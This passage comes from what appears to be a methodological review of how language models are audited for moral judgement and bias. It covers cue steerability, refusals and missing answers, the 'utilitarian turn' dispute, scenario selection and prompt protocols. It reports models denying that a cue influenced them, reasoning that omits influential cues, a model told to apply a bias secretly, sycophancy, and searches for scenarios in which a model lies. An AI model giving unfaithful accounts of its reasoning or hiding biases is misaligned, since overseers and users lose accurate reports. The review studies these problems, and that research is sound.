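An asymmetry can also be welcome, as when cues move models away from a stereotype more easily than further into it. On BBQ questions about who had a bad quality, the models chose the low-income person 68% of the time. Cues towards the high-income person reduced this to 49%, while cues towards the low-income person raised it only to 71%.

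### When a cue backfires

On triage, 17.7% of significant effects backfired, meaning they went against the cue, compared with 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. The rates varied widely between models. With reasoning off, about three quarters of GPT-5.2's significant effects were backfires, while DeepSeek had almost none. The per-model rates imply that GPT-5.2 produced 35 of the 84 backfires on triage and nearly all of those on BBQ.

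It is tempting to read a backfire as defiance, but the three choice rates allow a closer look. If *L* is the log-odds of choosing B, the asymmetry works out as

$$s(B) - s(A) = L_A + L_B - 2L_0$$

where the subscripts stand for the cue towards A, the cue towards B and no cue. This is twice the distance between the cue-free result and the midpoint of the two cued results. In other words, asymmetry measures the shift that both cues produce, whichever way they point. The same split can be made in percentage points. The shared shift is the average of the two cued rates minus the cue-free rate, and the directional shift is half the difference between the cued rates.

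| Model and group chosen | No cue | Cue for this group | Cue for the other | Shared shift | Directional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, one age group (BBQ) | 47% | 95% | 2% | +1.5 | +46.5 |
| GPT-5.2, the young (triage) | 57% | 90% | 70% | +23 | +10 |
| GPT-5.2, patients from a bus station | 47% | 81% | 88% | +37.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.2, Christian visa applicants | 89% | 11% | 98% | −34.5 | −43.5 |

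The last two rows come from small pilot tests of more realistic decisions, and GPT-5.2 had reasoning off in both.

In the second row, GPT-5.2 saved the young more often when the user preferred to save the old, which counts as a backfire. The model did respond to the user's preference, by 10 points, but a larger shift towards the young hid that response. This shift occurred whichever group the user preferred, perhaps because any mention of age made age seem relevant. The pattern held across ten rewordings of the cue.

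Blandfort and colleagues tested the effect of merely mentioning a group by replacing some cues with irrelevant sentences about the same groups. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, a survey about which group listened to more jazz had an average steerability of 0.67, not far below the 0.83 for a survey about whom to save. Across all four cues tested this way, though, the relevant versions had about twice the effect on this model.

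The visa case is a real reversal, because the cue said that the office had typically put one group first and GPT-5.2 then favoured the other. This could be a sensible response, since a record of favouring Christians suggests that Muslims have been kept waiting. In the triage scenarios, the models often mentioned discrimination in their written reasoning when a cue backfired, and in one case a model saved nine Nigerians instead of ten Americans. A researcher who labels a cue "towards A" is therefore assuming that the model should treat it as a reason to choose A.

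### Asking the model whether the cue mattered

After GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek made a choice, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence that choice and, if so, whether it had. Both models had reasoning off, and a third model classified the replies. In the conditions with a significant backfire, the models named the cue but denied that it had any effect in 78% of 5,200 replies. All but 100 of the 5,200 came from GPT-5.2. In the other 100, DeepSeek usually admitted that the cue had affected its choice.

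Blandfort and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the manipulation but has no insight into its own contrary reaction. The 78% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the backfire is measured across a whole condition, while each denial is about a single choice. If a cue raises a choice rate from 57% to 70%, it may have changed only 13 choices in every 100. A model with perfect self-knowledge could truthfully deny any effect in the other 87.

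One of the published denials was probably true. After being told that people tend to prefer saving the elderly, GPT-5.2 saved three people from the other group instead of two elderly people and said it had simply saved more lives. Without any cue, it chose the larger group more than 95% of the time in every comparison except rich against poor.

On BBQ, GPT-5.2 reported an effect in 79% of trials where the cue worked as intended, but in 25% of trials where it backfired. The model may be checking whether its answer matches the cue, which anyone reading the conversation could do. Its reply shows that it noticed the cue, but gives little information about how much the cue influenced its answer.

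It is better to ask the model what it would have answered without the cue, because a researcher can check the reply by running the prompt without it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) used this method on models that take both text and images, asking them to predict their answer if one input were missing. With reworded versions of the question, two models' answers changed more often than the models predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, and less often in four. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal such errors. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe themselves very consistently, but that the descriptions fit other models about as well.

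### Evidence and pressure

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two requirements for avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A model should keep its answer under pressure alone and change it when the evidence changes. A model that ignored everything users said would meet only the first requirement.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses different follow-up messages to test whether a model is deferring to the user or responding to evidence on factual questions. In one, the user proposes a wrong answer and asks if the model is sure. Another supplies a reference note with real evidence, and a third presents the same evidence as the user's own opinion. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of attributing the evidence to the user.

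A model can also react too much or too little to real evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. *BASIL* (2025) compares how models change their beliefs with how probability theory requires them to change. It found that when models had reacted too little to the evidence, social pressure usually brought them closer to the correct answer, so a smaller error doesn't prove that a model is resisting pressure.

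Moral dilemmas rarely have a correct answer, so researchers have to decide for themselves whether a cue is relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added six persuasion cues to Reddit stories. Three were meant to increase blame of the narrator: an expression of guilt, disapproval from friends, and an admission that this had happened before. The others were meant to reduce it: a claim of innocence, approval from friends, and a remark that the other person always behaves this way. Some of these cues, such as a history of similar behaviour, are arguably evidence, but a claim of innocence adds no facts about the quarrel.

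These cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Disapproval from friends had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. The claim of innocence backfired, as in the story about the tea. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious.

Much of the backfire may instead come from adding any comment about fault, with no special distrust of people who defend themselves. The cues meant to increase blame moved 1,931 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 601 away. The cues meant to reduce it also moved more verdicts towards blame (1,404) than away (938). With about 35,000 verdicts in each group, the net shifts towards blame are 3.8 and 1.3 points. Splitting these effects as before gives a shared shift of about 2.5 points towards blame and a directional shift of only 1.2.

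Rewriting probably doesn't explain the shared shift, since small neutral edits by the same model did not push judgements towards blame. But some edits that added a claim of innocence, as in the tea story, also removed an expression of doubt or remorse, and that removal could itself increase blame.

In Blandfort and colleagues' triage test, turning on reasoning weakened the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and roles by an average of 65%. On BBQ, it weakened their effect by 5% to 26%. But on both tests, it more than tripled the effect of the worked examples. In their written reasoning, the models treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule. When the examples favoured right-handed people, for instance, Grok looked for a reason why right-handedness might be valuable.

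On BBQ, average steerability rose with reasoning in three of the four models tested with and without it. Testing only emotional appeals and user preferences would suggest that reasoning makes models harder to steer. On triage, the size of the increase for worked examples is uncertain because Qwen3 with reasoning often gave no valid answer when the prompt included them.

### Emotional context that argues for nothing

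Context can change a model's verdict without recommending an answer. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images for *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They put each text before a moral question and read the answer probabilities from the model, which avoids most of the chance variation in sampled replies.

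In ambiguous dilemmas, the texts shifted the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of text. They also affected clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the action that followed common moral rules.

That comparison is with no added text. Compared with neutral texts, the unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's 30-point drop came from adding a text, whatever its mood. Mood clearly mattered in another test, where unpleasant texts made Gemma 3 4B 48 points more likely to call someone's behaviour wrong than no text did, and 53 points more likely than neutral texts did. Without the neutral texts, both results could have been attributed to mood.

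Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in Gemma and Llama. The experiments in the main text used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and GPT-4.1, which showed smaller effects. The results therefore probably overstate the problem in current large models.

Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that an earlier bad experience with a roommate might have left the user in a bad mood, and used this to predict what the user would do. That reasoning makes sense for predicting behaviour, but the model was asked what to choose. Part of the effect may come from models confusing a question about what to choose with one about what the user will do.

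### Searching for influences nobody planted

All these audits test cues that a researcher thought of, and studies of unstated influences usually plant a cue too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added a biased hint to a question and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it when the answer flipped. Such hints still moved between 20% and 45% of answers to the suggested option in *Lie to Me* (2026), depending on which of the 12 reasoning models was tested.

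Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that nobody planted. Their program works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample cases and proposes features that might affect the decision.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of a case, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes it.
3. Another model rejects features whose edits also change something else. This removed 42% of the candidates.
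4. The model under test decides both versions of many cases, and the program checks whether more decisions flip one way than the other, with a correction for the number of features tested.
5. The program discards any feature that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues used a program to test seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The program found preferences for women and ethnic minorities, mostly of 2 to 6 percentage points. Earlier researchers had found these preferences by hand in hiring. The program also found preferences they had not looked for, including for formal writing in loan applications and for Spanish skills in job applications. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, the program detected it in 34 of 40 cases.

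When a model's decision flips and it doesn't mention the added cue, the flip may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. The published significance level implies that about 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, roughly 220 in favour of those applicants and 130 against. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, religion decided at least 90 of the 350, or about a quarter. In many of the others, the model was right not to mention religion. But even if religion decided the outcome in every case where the model cited it, the model still failed to mention it in about half of the cases it decided.

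The search can find only features that the first model proposes, and it has so far covered administrative decisions, not moral dilemmas. The method could be applied to dilemmas with two options, and researchers can add their own candidate features to the list. They would still have to judge whether each feature it finds is a bias or a legitimate reason that the model did not state.

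## Refusals, discarded answers and the choice of scenarios

Sometimes a model refuses to give a verdict, avoids the question or writes something unreadable. Many researchers delete these replies and calculate their results from the rest. This can distort the results, because models rarely refuse equally often under every scenario and wording.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with past or present mental health conditions. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and others asked what action to take on matters such as housing assistance. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. On the questions about feelings, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 times out of 60 for North Koreans and 20 out of 60 for Americans. On the questions about action, it refused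 58 times out of 60 for North Koreans and 33 out of 60 for Americans. Deleting the refusals would hide this difference and leave only two answers about action for North Koreans to compare with 27 for Americans.

Keeping the refusals did not help when tools scored each reply separately. Kashif and colleagues ran them through seven bias-detection tools, including word lists and language models acting as judges. Most of the tools that could tell replies apart rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often seemed to face less bias. One word list registered the gap in refusals, but only because it contains "can" and its software splits "can't" in two. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in completed answers.

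A text search can miscount refusals. Twenty of Llama's refusals had a curly apostrophe in "can't", so a search for the straight one missed them. On the questions about action, this error made Llama appear to refuse 1.15 times as often for North Koreans as for Americans, when the true ratio was 1.76. Himmelreich had to correct for the same apostrophe in 134 replies from OpenAI's o3.

Deleting whole questions tends to remove the most sensitive ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with European Social Survey respondents, and its main analysis left out questions that a model refused completely. These included the two questions that people most often declined to answer: where they stood between left and right, and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work.

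### The dispute over a "utilitarian turn"

Refusals are central to a dispute about whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more likely to favour harming one person to save several. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) took the idea from research on people, some of which links utilitarian judgements to slow, deliberate thinking. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, they compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering.

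They used the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Each prompt named the dilemma, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and requested only a yes or no and the number of deaths. They sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times.

| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Evaded | Refused |
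|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues saw clear evidence of a systematic shift. They wondered whether smarter models are more susceptible to moral arithmetic because personal rights are harder to put into practice. They acknowledged that they had tested few dilemmas and had not varied the prompts.

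The size of the footbridge shift depends on whether refusals and evasions are counted. As a share of all replies, "yes" rose by 40 percentage points. Pfeffer and colleagues attributed the refusals to content restrictions, excluded them, and reported a rise of almost 60 points. Excluding the evasions as well would increase the rise to 67 points.

Missing answers cannot explain why GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers was lower than o1-mini's on the footbridge and trolley prompts. Even if every missing answer from GPT-4o had been "yes" and every one from o1-mini "no", GPT-4o's share would have been only 11% on the footbridge, against 40% for o1-mini, and 69% on the trolley, against 99%.

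Different prompts could, though. In March 2026, Himmelreich repeated the test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. Each model received four versions of the prompt 100 times each: the original, the one with "No or Yes", the one with a description and the one about permissibility. On the trolley problem, these were the rates of "yes", with the share of replies that were neither "yes" nor "no" in brackets where it exceeded 5%:

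| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% (69%) | 100% | 100% | 86% (14%) |
| Reversed order | 14% (72%) | 88% | 100% | 94% (6%) |
| Described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% (6%) |
| Permissible | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o's low rate came from safety refusals triggered by the request for advice, and that all four models favour pulling the lever once the prompt's confounds are removed. On this reading, reasoning made the answers more consistent but no more utilitarian.

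The result undermines the claim of a utilitarian turn on the trolley problem, since the older model gives the same answer as the reasoning models when the wording changes. Refusals only partly explain the original difference between the models. In another of Himmelreich's versions, the question was "Should you pull the lever?" instead of "Should I". GPT-4o never refused and evaded only three times, yet it answered "no" 59 times and "yes" 38 times, so removing the refusals was not enough to make most of its answers utilitarian.

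GPT-4o-mini is also a poor counterexample. Himmelreich points out that it answered "yes" every time, although it is not a reasoning model. But when the prompt asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and explained what each answer meant, it still answered "yes" 91% of the time. Huang's formulas give it a "yes" bias of 0.91 and a stance of only 0.09. Because of this reversal, which Himmelreich also notes, the model's perfect score is very weak evidence of its stance on pulling the lever. The two reasoning models passed this check, never answering "yes".

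On the footbridge, part of the original finding survived. Each cell gives "yes" and then "no", and the remaining replies were refusals or evasions.

| Model | Original | Reversed order | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% / 97% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% / 93% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 92% / 8% |
| o3-mini | 2% / 12% | 2% / 46% | 71% / 29% | 53% / 47% |
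| o3 | 5% / 40% | 6% / 66% | 43% / 27% | 9% / 88% |

When the prompt described the dilemma, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71% of replies and o3 in at least 43%, while GPT-4o never did. That gap remains however the refusals are counted. Under the original wording, however, the reasoning models said "yes" only 2% and 5% of the time, far below o1-mini's 40%. The highest rate in the table, 92%, came from a model without reasoning. The data show that these reasoning models endorse pushing more often than GPT-4o does under some wordings, but they can't show that reasoning is the cause, because there are only two models on each side and all come from one company.

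Calling any of these models utilitarian may also be a mistake. *On the Wrong Track* makes this objection to the research on people. Deliberate thinking may help produce the judgement that one should push the man, but that doesn't make the thinking utilitarian, and almost everyone who gives such answers also follows moral rules in other cases. GPT-4o doesn't fit a single theory either, since it always pulls the lever when the prompt describes the dilemma but never pushes the man.

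### How far missing answers could move the result

GPT-4o's replies to the original trolley prompt (14% "yes", 17% "no" and 69% neither) give a "yes" rate of 45% once the missing answers are left out. To take 45% as the model's leaning, a researcher must assume that the missing answers would have split in the same proportions. Without that assumption, the rate of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \underbrace{0.45 \times 0.31}_{\text{committed}} + \underbrace{u \times 0.69}_{\text{missing}}$$

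where *u* is the share of the missing answers that would have been "yes" if the model had committed itself. Nothing in the data says what *u* is. If it is 0, the rate is 14%, and if it is 1, the rate is 83%.

The economist Charles Manski developed the modern theory of such bounds. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that missing data are a different problem from a small sample, because collecting more data also brings in more missing answers. If GPT-4o kept failing to commit itself 69% of the time, a million requests would leave the range just as wide. With 100 requests, chance error also adds about 7 points of uncertainty at each end.

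The 45% rests on the assumption that answers are "missing at random", meaning that whether an answer is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Manski considers this rarely credible outside ideal experiments. In 1954, three statisticians suggested a worst-case treatment of survey non-response, but one of them, William Cochran, later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. Manski replies, in effect, that a wide range accurately reflects how little the data establish. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but fewer people will believe the result.

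Even when refusals leave a wide range of possible results, that range can settle a question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked language models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda. Mistral Large voted "yes" on 17% of them in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting all those refusals as "no" would lower the Romansh rate to about 48%, which is still far above 17%, so the language changed Mistral's votes however the refusals are counted.

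The bounds cover missing answers under only one wording. When the prompt described the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered "yes" 100% of the time, above the upper bound of 83%. The new wording must have changed some of the "no" answers as well as the refusals. This is further evidence that refusals are only part of the explanation.

The calculation also assumes that the model has a verdict even when it doesn't give one. Pfeffer and colleagues remark that declining to say yes or no may acknowledge that a dilemma is ambiguous. In that case, the split of 14%, 17% and 69% is already the full result.

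### When a narrower range is justified

A researcher who knows why some answers are missing can sometimes narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this with HIV tests in Malawi. Some results were missing because of careless data collection, which had nothing to do with whether the person was infected. The analysis can treat those results as missing at random and assume the worst case only for the others. In a model audit, answers lost to a dropped connection or a server fault would count as missing at random.

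If the 21 outright refusals among GPT-4o's 100 replies came from a filter that reacts only to the prompt, and not to the answer the model was about to give, they can be excluded. That leaves 14 "yes", 17 "no" and 48 evasions, and narrows the range slightly, to between 18% and 78%. But a filter might well block more of the replies that endorse a killing, and then even this slight narrowing would be unjustified.

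The line between a refusal and an evasion is also uncertain. In an earlier run of 1,000 requests to GPT-4o, many replies began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich found 137 refusals when these replies were counted as evasions and 436 when they were counted as refusals. The "yes" rate was 30% of all replies. Deleting the refusals raises it to 35% under the first count and 54% under the second, and deleting everything except a clear "yes" or "no" raises it to 59%.

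About 50 of the non-committal replies mostly asked for more details, which is reasonable when the prompt gives only the dilemma's name. Few evaluations would credit this. In their review, Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information.

Repeating a request until the model commits to an answer gives the same figure as deleting uncommitted answers, but the published table would show almost no missing data. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, repeated each request up to ten times until the model gave a decision and a reason in the right format. Most of their models needed fewer than two attempts on average, so retrying probably mattered little there. With GPT-4o's original trolley prompt, ten attempts would produce a committed answer about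 98% of the time, and 45% of those answers would be "yes".

Even with retries, refusals can remove a particular group from the analysis. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B played 627 people answering a survey about abortion. It refused for 8% to 10% of them on each of three runs, but only 17 people (2.7%) had no answers after all three. If refusals were random, fewer than one person on average would have been refused every time. Something about those 17 made a refusal likely, and the analysis left them out.

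Rewording the question can also recover answers, but the answers depend on the new wording. On the footbridge dilemma, o3-mini refused 86% of the original prompts. Printing "No or Yes" in the prompt cut refusals to 52%, and the net increase in answers was entirely "no". Describing the dilemma eliminated refusals, and 71% of the answers were "yes". There may be no fact about how the model would have answered the refused prompts that is independent of the wording used to get an answer.

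### A longer prompt with more refusals

Refusals can also distort a comparison between two prompts. In Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, three small models answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, while playing people from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The basic prompt named only the country, while the advanced prompt added a profile built from the country's average survey answers. Llama 3.2 3B refused 10% of the time with the basic prompt and 30% with the advanced one.

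Missing answers can hide an effect of the profile. In an invented case, 60% of the answers given favour a certain value both with and without the profile. If 10% of answers are missing without the profile and 30% are missing with it, the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 64% without the profile and from 42% to 72% with it. The profile could therefore have lowered support by as much as 22 points or raised it by as much as 18.

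Dang and colleagues avoid refusals by turning each survey question into a dilemma with two options. They take the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" as its next token and divide one by the sum of both. This gives a number for every dilemma but ignores every other token, including the "I" that begins "I can't help with that". A model with a 14% probability of "A", 17% of "B" and 69% of starting a refusal would score 45% for "A", the same as if its refusals had been deleted.

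The forced choice also removes the middle of the scale. In the direct questions, 40% of Qwen 3 4B's answers were a 5 or a 6 out of 10. Dang and colleagues treat this as an artefact, and it may be one, but a model without a strong leaning would also answer this way.

### Where scenarios come from

Researchers exclude far more situations by choosing scenarios than models do by refusing to answer. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 37 used artificial dilemmas, 24 used staged everyday situations and 14 used real-life cases, with some papers using more than one kind. The scenario sets ranged from eight medical vignettes to over 97,000 versions of the trolley problem, so a large set may still cover only one kind of dilemma.

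Nearly all the papers gave the model a short text in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. By their count, only one paper supplied a raw stream of information. A model's verdicts on these prepared cases may therefore not predict well what it would do when nobody has pointed out a moral question.

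Each source of scenarios favours certain kinds of case. Philosophers designed the famous dilemmas to set moral theories against each other, so the choice of dilemma can determine the label a model gets. GPT-4o would look completely utilitarian in a study that used only the described trolley problem, and the opposite in one that used only the footbridge. Forum posts describe real quarrels, but only those that someone thought worth posting, and usually as told by one of the people involved.

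Other collections leave out easy cases on purpose. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) examined four scenario collections behind an earlier test called STONIC. Two of them contain dilemmas written or generated so that they should have no clear answer. Scherrer and colleagues' set had 687 clear cases and 680 ambiguous ones, but STONIC used only the ambiguous ones. Such cases help reveal differences between models. But a model's answers are easiest to sway when it is nearly undecided, so a set of hard cases will overstate how inconsistent the model is in ordinary ones.

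Comparisons between models may be less sensitive to the choice of scenarios than the scores themselves. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of legitimate options that reflected different cultural values, and varied the topic and the model's role. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. A claim such as "this model prefers tradition 60% of the time" therefore needs a description of the scenarios, even if "this model prefers tradition more than that one" would hold on other scenarios.

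### Conclusions that changed with the scenarios

Samway and colleagues gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. They sorted the models' reasons into consequentialist ones, such as saving more lives, and deontological ones, which appeal to duties and rules. Overall, they found no significant link between a model's share of consequentialist reasons and its score on a general knowledge test, a result that bears directly on the utilitarian turn.

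Splitting the dilemmas by relative group size showed that more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when one group was larger, but more deontological reasons when the groups were equal. Anyone who tested only dilemmas that set one life against five, as both of Pfeffer and colleagues' do, would conclude that more capable models are more utilitarian, and anyone who used only equal groups would conclude the reverse.

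Part of the contrast comes from the dilemmas themselves, because saving more lives can't be a reason for a choice when both options save the same number. That explains why the two kinds of dilemma differ, but not why the difference grows with model capability. The study also classified reasons, whereas Pfeffer and colleagues counted verdicts.

Barmettler found a similar reversal in politics. On a Swiss election questionnaire, eight leading models agreed with the Social Democrats an average of 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On the referenda, they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. Barmettler concludes that the left-wing bias reported in earlier research may not extend beyond abstract questionnaires.

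The two tests differed in format as well as in their questions. The questionnaire had four possible answers and included arguments for and against, while the main referendum test allowed only "yes" or "no" and gave a short summary. Grok and Mistral also voted "no" on 94% and 83% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler calls this an aversion to change, but every "no" was also a vote for the status quo, so it could equally be a bias towards the word "no". Either would reduce agreement with left-wing parties, which recommend change more often. But the other six models had no clear lean towards "no", so this can't be the whole explanation.

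Refusals also affected which models were included. Barmettler left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the referendum results because it refused 98% of the short German questions. It refused only 13% when given the full official text.

### Scenarios chosen for their results

The greatest distortion arises when researchers choose scenarios by looking at the models' answers. Two identical models that each pick option A with 90% probability on every dilemma will disagree on about 18% of the dilemmas in a single run, purely by chance. If a researcher keeps only those dilemmas, the models disagree on 100% of the final set and look like opposites. On a second run of that set, they would disagree on only about 18%.

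Searching for a striking answer works the same way. Suppose a model lies 2% of the time in each of 1,000 scenarios, and a program runs each scenario ten times. About 16 scenarios will produce at least two lies by luck. A researcher who publishes those 16 with their original results will report that the model lies in at least 20% of runs. Fresh runs of the same scenarios would show a rate of about 2%, so the runs used to select a scenario should never count towards its published rate.

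Fresh runs don't help when the scenarios really are unusual. Say that ten of the 1,000 scenarios make the model lie 60% of the time and the other 990 only 0.1% of the time. A successful search finds the ten and correctly reports 60%, yet the average over all 1,000 is 0.7%. Even 0.7% isn't the rate in general use, which depends on how often each kind of situation arises:

$$\text{rate in use} = \sum_k (\text{share of conversations of kind } k) \times (\text{rate of lying in kind } k)$$

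If situations like the ten come up once in 100,000 conversations, and all the others are like the 990, the lying rate in use is about 0.1%. The search measures one of the lying rates very well but doesn't measure how often each kind of situation comes up. The insider-trading scenario has the same limitation.

Comparing models on scenarios found by a search can also be unfair. A search that uses one model's answers collects scenarios where that model does badly. If that model then lies in 60% of runs and another model in 5%, a search using the second model's answers might have produced the opposite result. It would be fairer to search for each model's failures with equal effort and test both models on every scenario found.

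Searching for scenarios is still a reasonable method. If a model lies in 60% of fresh runs of one scenario, that refutes the claim that it never lies, however rarely the scenario occurs.

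## Instructions, reasoning and the form of the reply

After choosing the scenarios, a researcher has to decide where to put the instructions, whether the model gives its verdict before or after explaining it, which answers it may choose from and how much it should reason first. These choices make up the protocol, the task set-up around a scenario. Changing the protocol can change the verdict even when the scenario's wording stays the same.

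Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on their Reddit dilemmas. In their main study, a single message contained the story, the definitions of five verdicts and a request for a verdict followed by a one-paragraph explanation. They compared this with three other protocols:

- explanation first, in which the model discussed the moral situation before giving its verdict
- system prompt, in which the instructions moved to a separate text that developers place ahead of the conversation, and the user's message contained only the story
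- unstructured, in which the model received the story alone, with no instruction to judge anyone and no list of verdicts

The sample consisted of 100 original stories and 1,100 edited ones. Each story was given to four models under each of the three new protocols, producing 14,400 replies. The table shows the share of verdicts on the original stories that differed from those under the main protocol.

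| Model | Explanation first | System prompt | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Across the whole sample, the structured protocols (those that asked for a verdict) agreed with each other 67.6% of the time. Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same under all three new protocols.

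### How far the sample inflates the flip rates

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any of their edits to the stories. However, the structured protocols flipped about as many verdicts as retelling the story did (24.3%). The two samples are also not comparable, because for the protocol experiment they drew equal numbers of texts from four of the verdicts GPT-4.1 had given. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts were "other at fault", by far the most stable verdict.

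Across all four protocols, 40.5% of "other at fault" verdicts changed at least once, compared with about 80% for each of the other three verdicts. The average is 71% because the sample has equal numbers of each verdict, and it would be about 58% with the usual share of "other at fault". That is still a lot of instability, but some of it is chance, and there is no noise-floor estimate for this sample. Claude's noise floor was 6.2% on the ordinary mix of stories and would be higher on this sample, so its 11% and 13% may be mostly noise.

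GPT-4.1's 39% under the system prompt is too large for that explanation. But the system prompt version also shortened the definitions. For example, the main protocol's definition of "no one at fault" added that nobody needs to be held accountable, and the shorter version left this out. Moving the full text unedited into the system prompt would show whether GPT-4.1 responded to the placement or to the missing words.

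The order of verdict and explanation could matter because the model computes its verdict from the text before it, including any explanation. An explanation that comes afterwards can only justify a verdict already given. The share of verdicts blaming exactly one side was slightly lower under the explanation-first protocol than under the main protocol (67.2% against 71.0%), and higher with the system prompt (78.8%).

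### Free advice and the missing verdict

The largest change came from the unstructured protocol, which did not ask for a judgement. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% under the main protocol to 9.2%. The models mostly offered support and practical advice, and 21.0% of their replies to the original stories contained no verdict. Even if all of those replies were counted as blaming only the narrator, the share would be only 30.2%.

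Part of the fall is probably a selection effect. The researchers picked texts so that half of GPT-4.1's verdicts under the main protocol blamed the narrator, alone or with others. Some of these texts would have drawn blame only under that protocol, so any other protocol would look more lenient. In the published counts, the two structured alternatives together moved 940 verdicts from blaming the narrator to clearing them and 295 the other way, a net change of about 320 each. The unstructured protocol moved 775 towards clearing the narrator and 100 towards blame, a net change of 675. Selection affects all three alike, so it could explain a net change of about 320 but not the additional change under the unstructured protocol.

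The unstructured result doesn't show that the models judged the narrator more favourably, since even a friend who believes you behaved badly may answer with advice about what to do next. It describes what users are likely to read when they tell a chatbot about a quarrel, while the structured results describe how the model responds when it is required to give a verdict. A researcher could check whether the two conflict by letting the model give its advice and then asking, in the same conversation, who was at fault.

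### Turning free replies into verdicts

Researchers must convert an unstructured reply into a verdict before they can count it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used GPT-4.1-mini for this and had two people label a sample of replies that included many ambiguous ones. With five categories, the two people agreed about two thirds of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.57 and 0.59, a moderate level.

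GPT-4.1-mini's labels matched one person's on 47.5% of the replies and the other's on 55.9%. Labelling disagreements alone could therefore make about half the verdicts in this difficult sample appear to flip. The error rate on ordinary replies should be lower, but the 55% flip rate for the unstructured protocol is not a reliable measure of how many judgements changed. GPT-4.1-mini also labelled 40% of the sample as having no verdict, compared with 15% to 19% for the two people, so the 21.0% reported above is probably too high.

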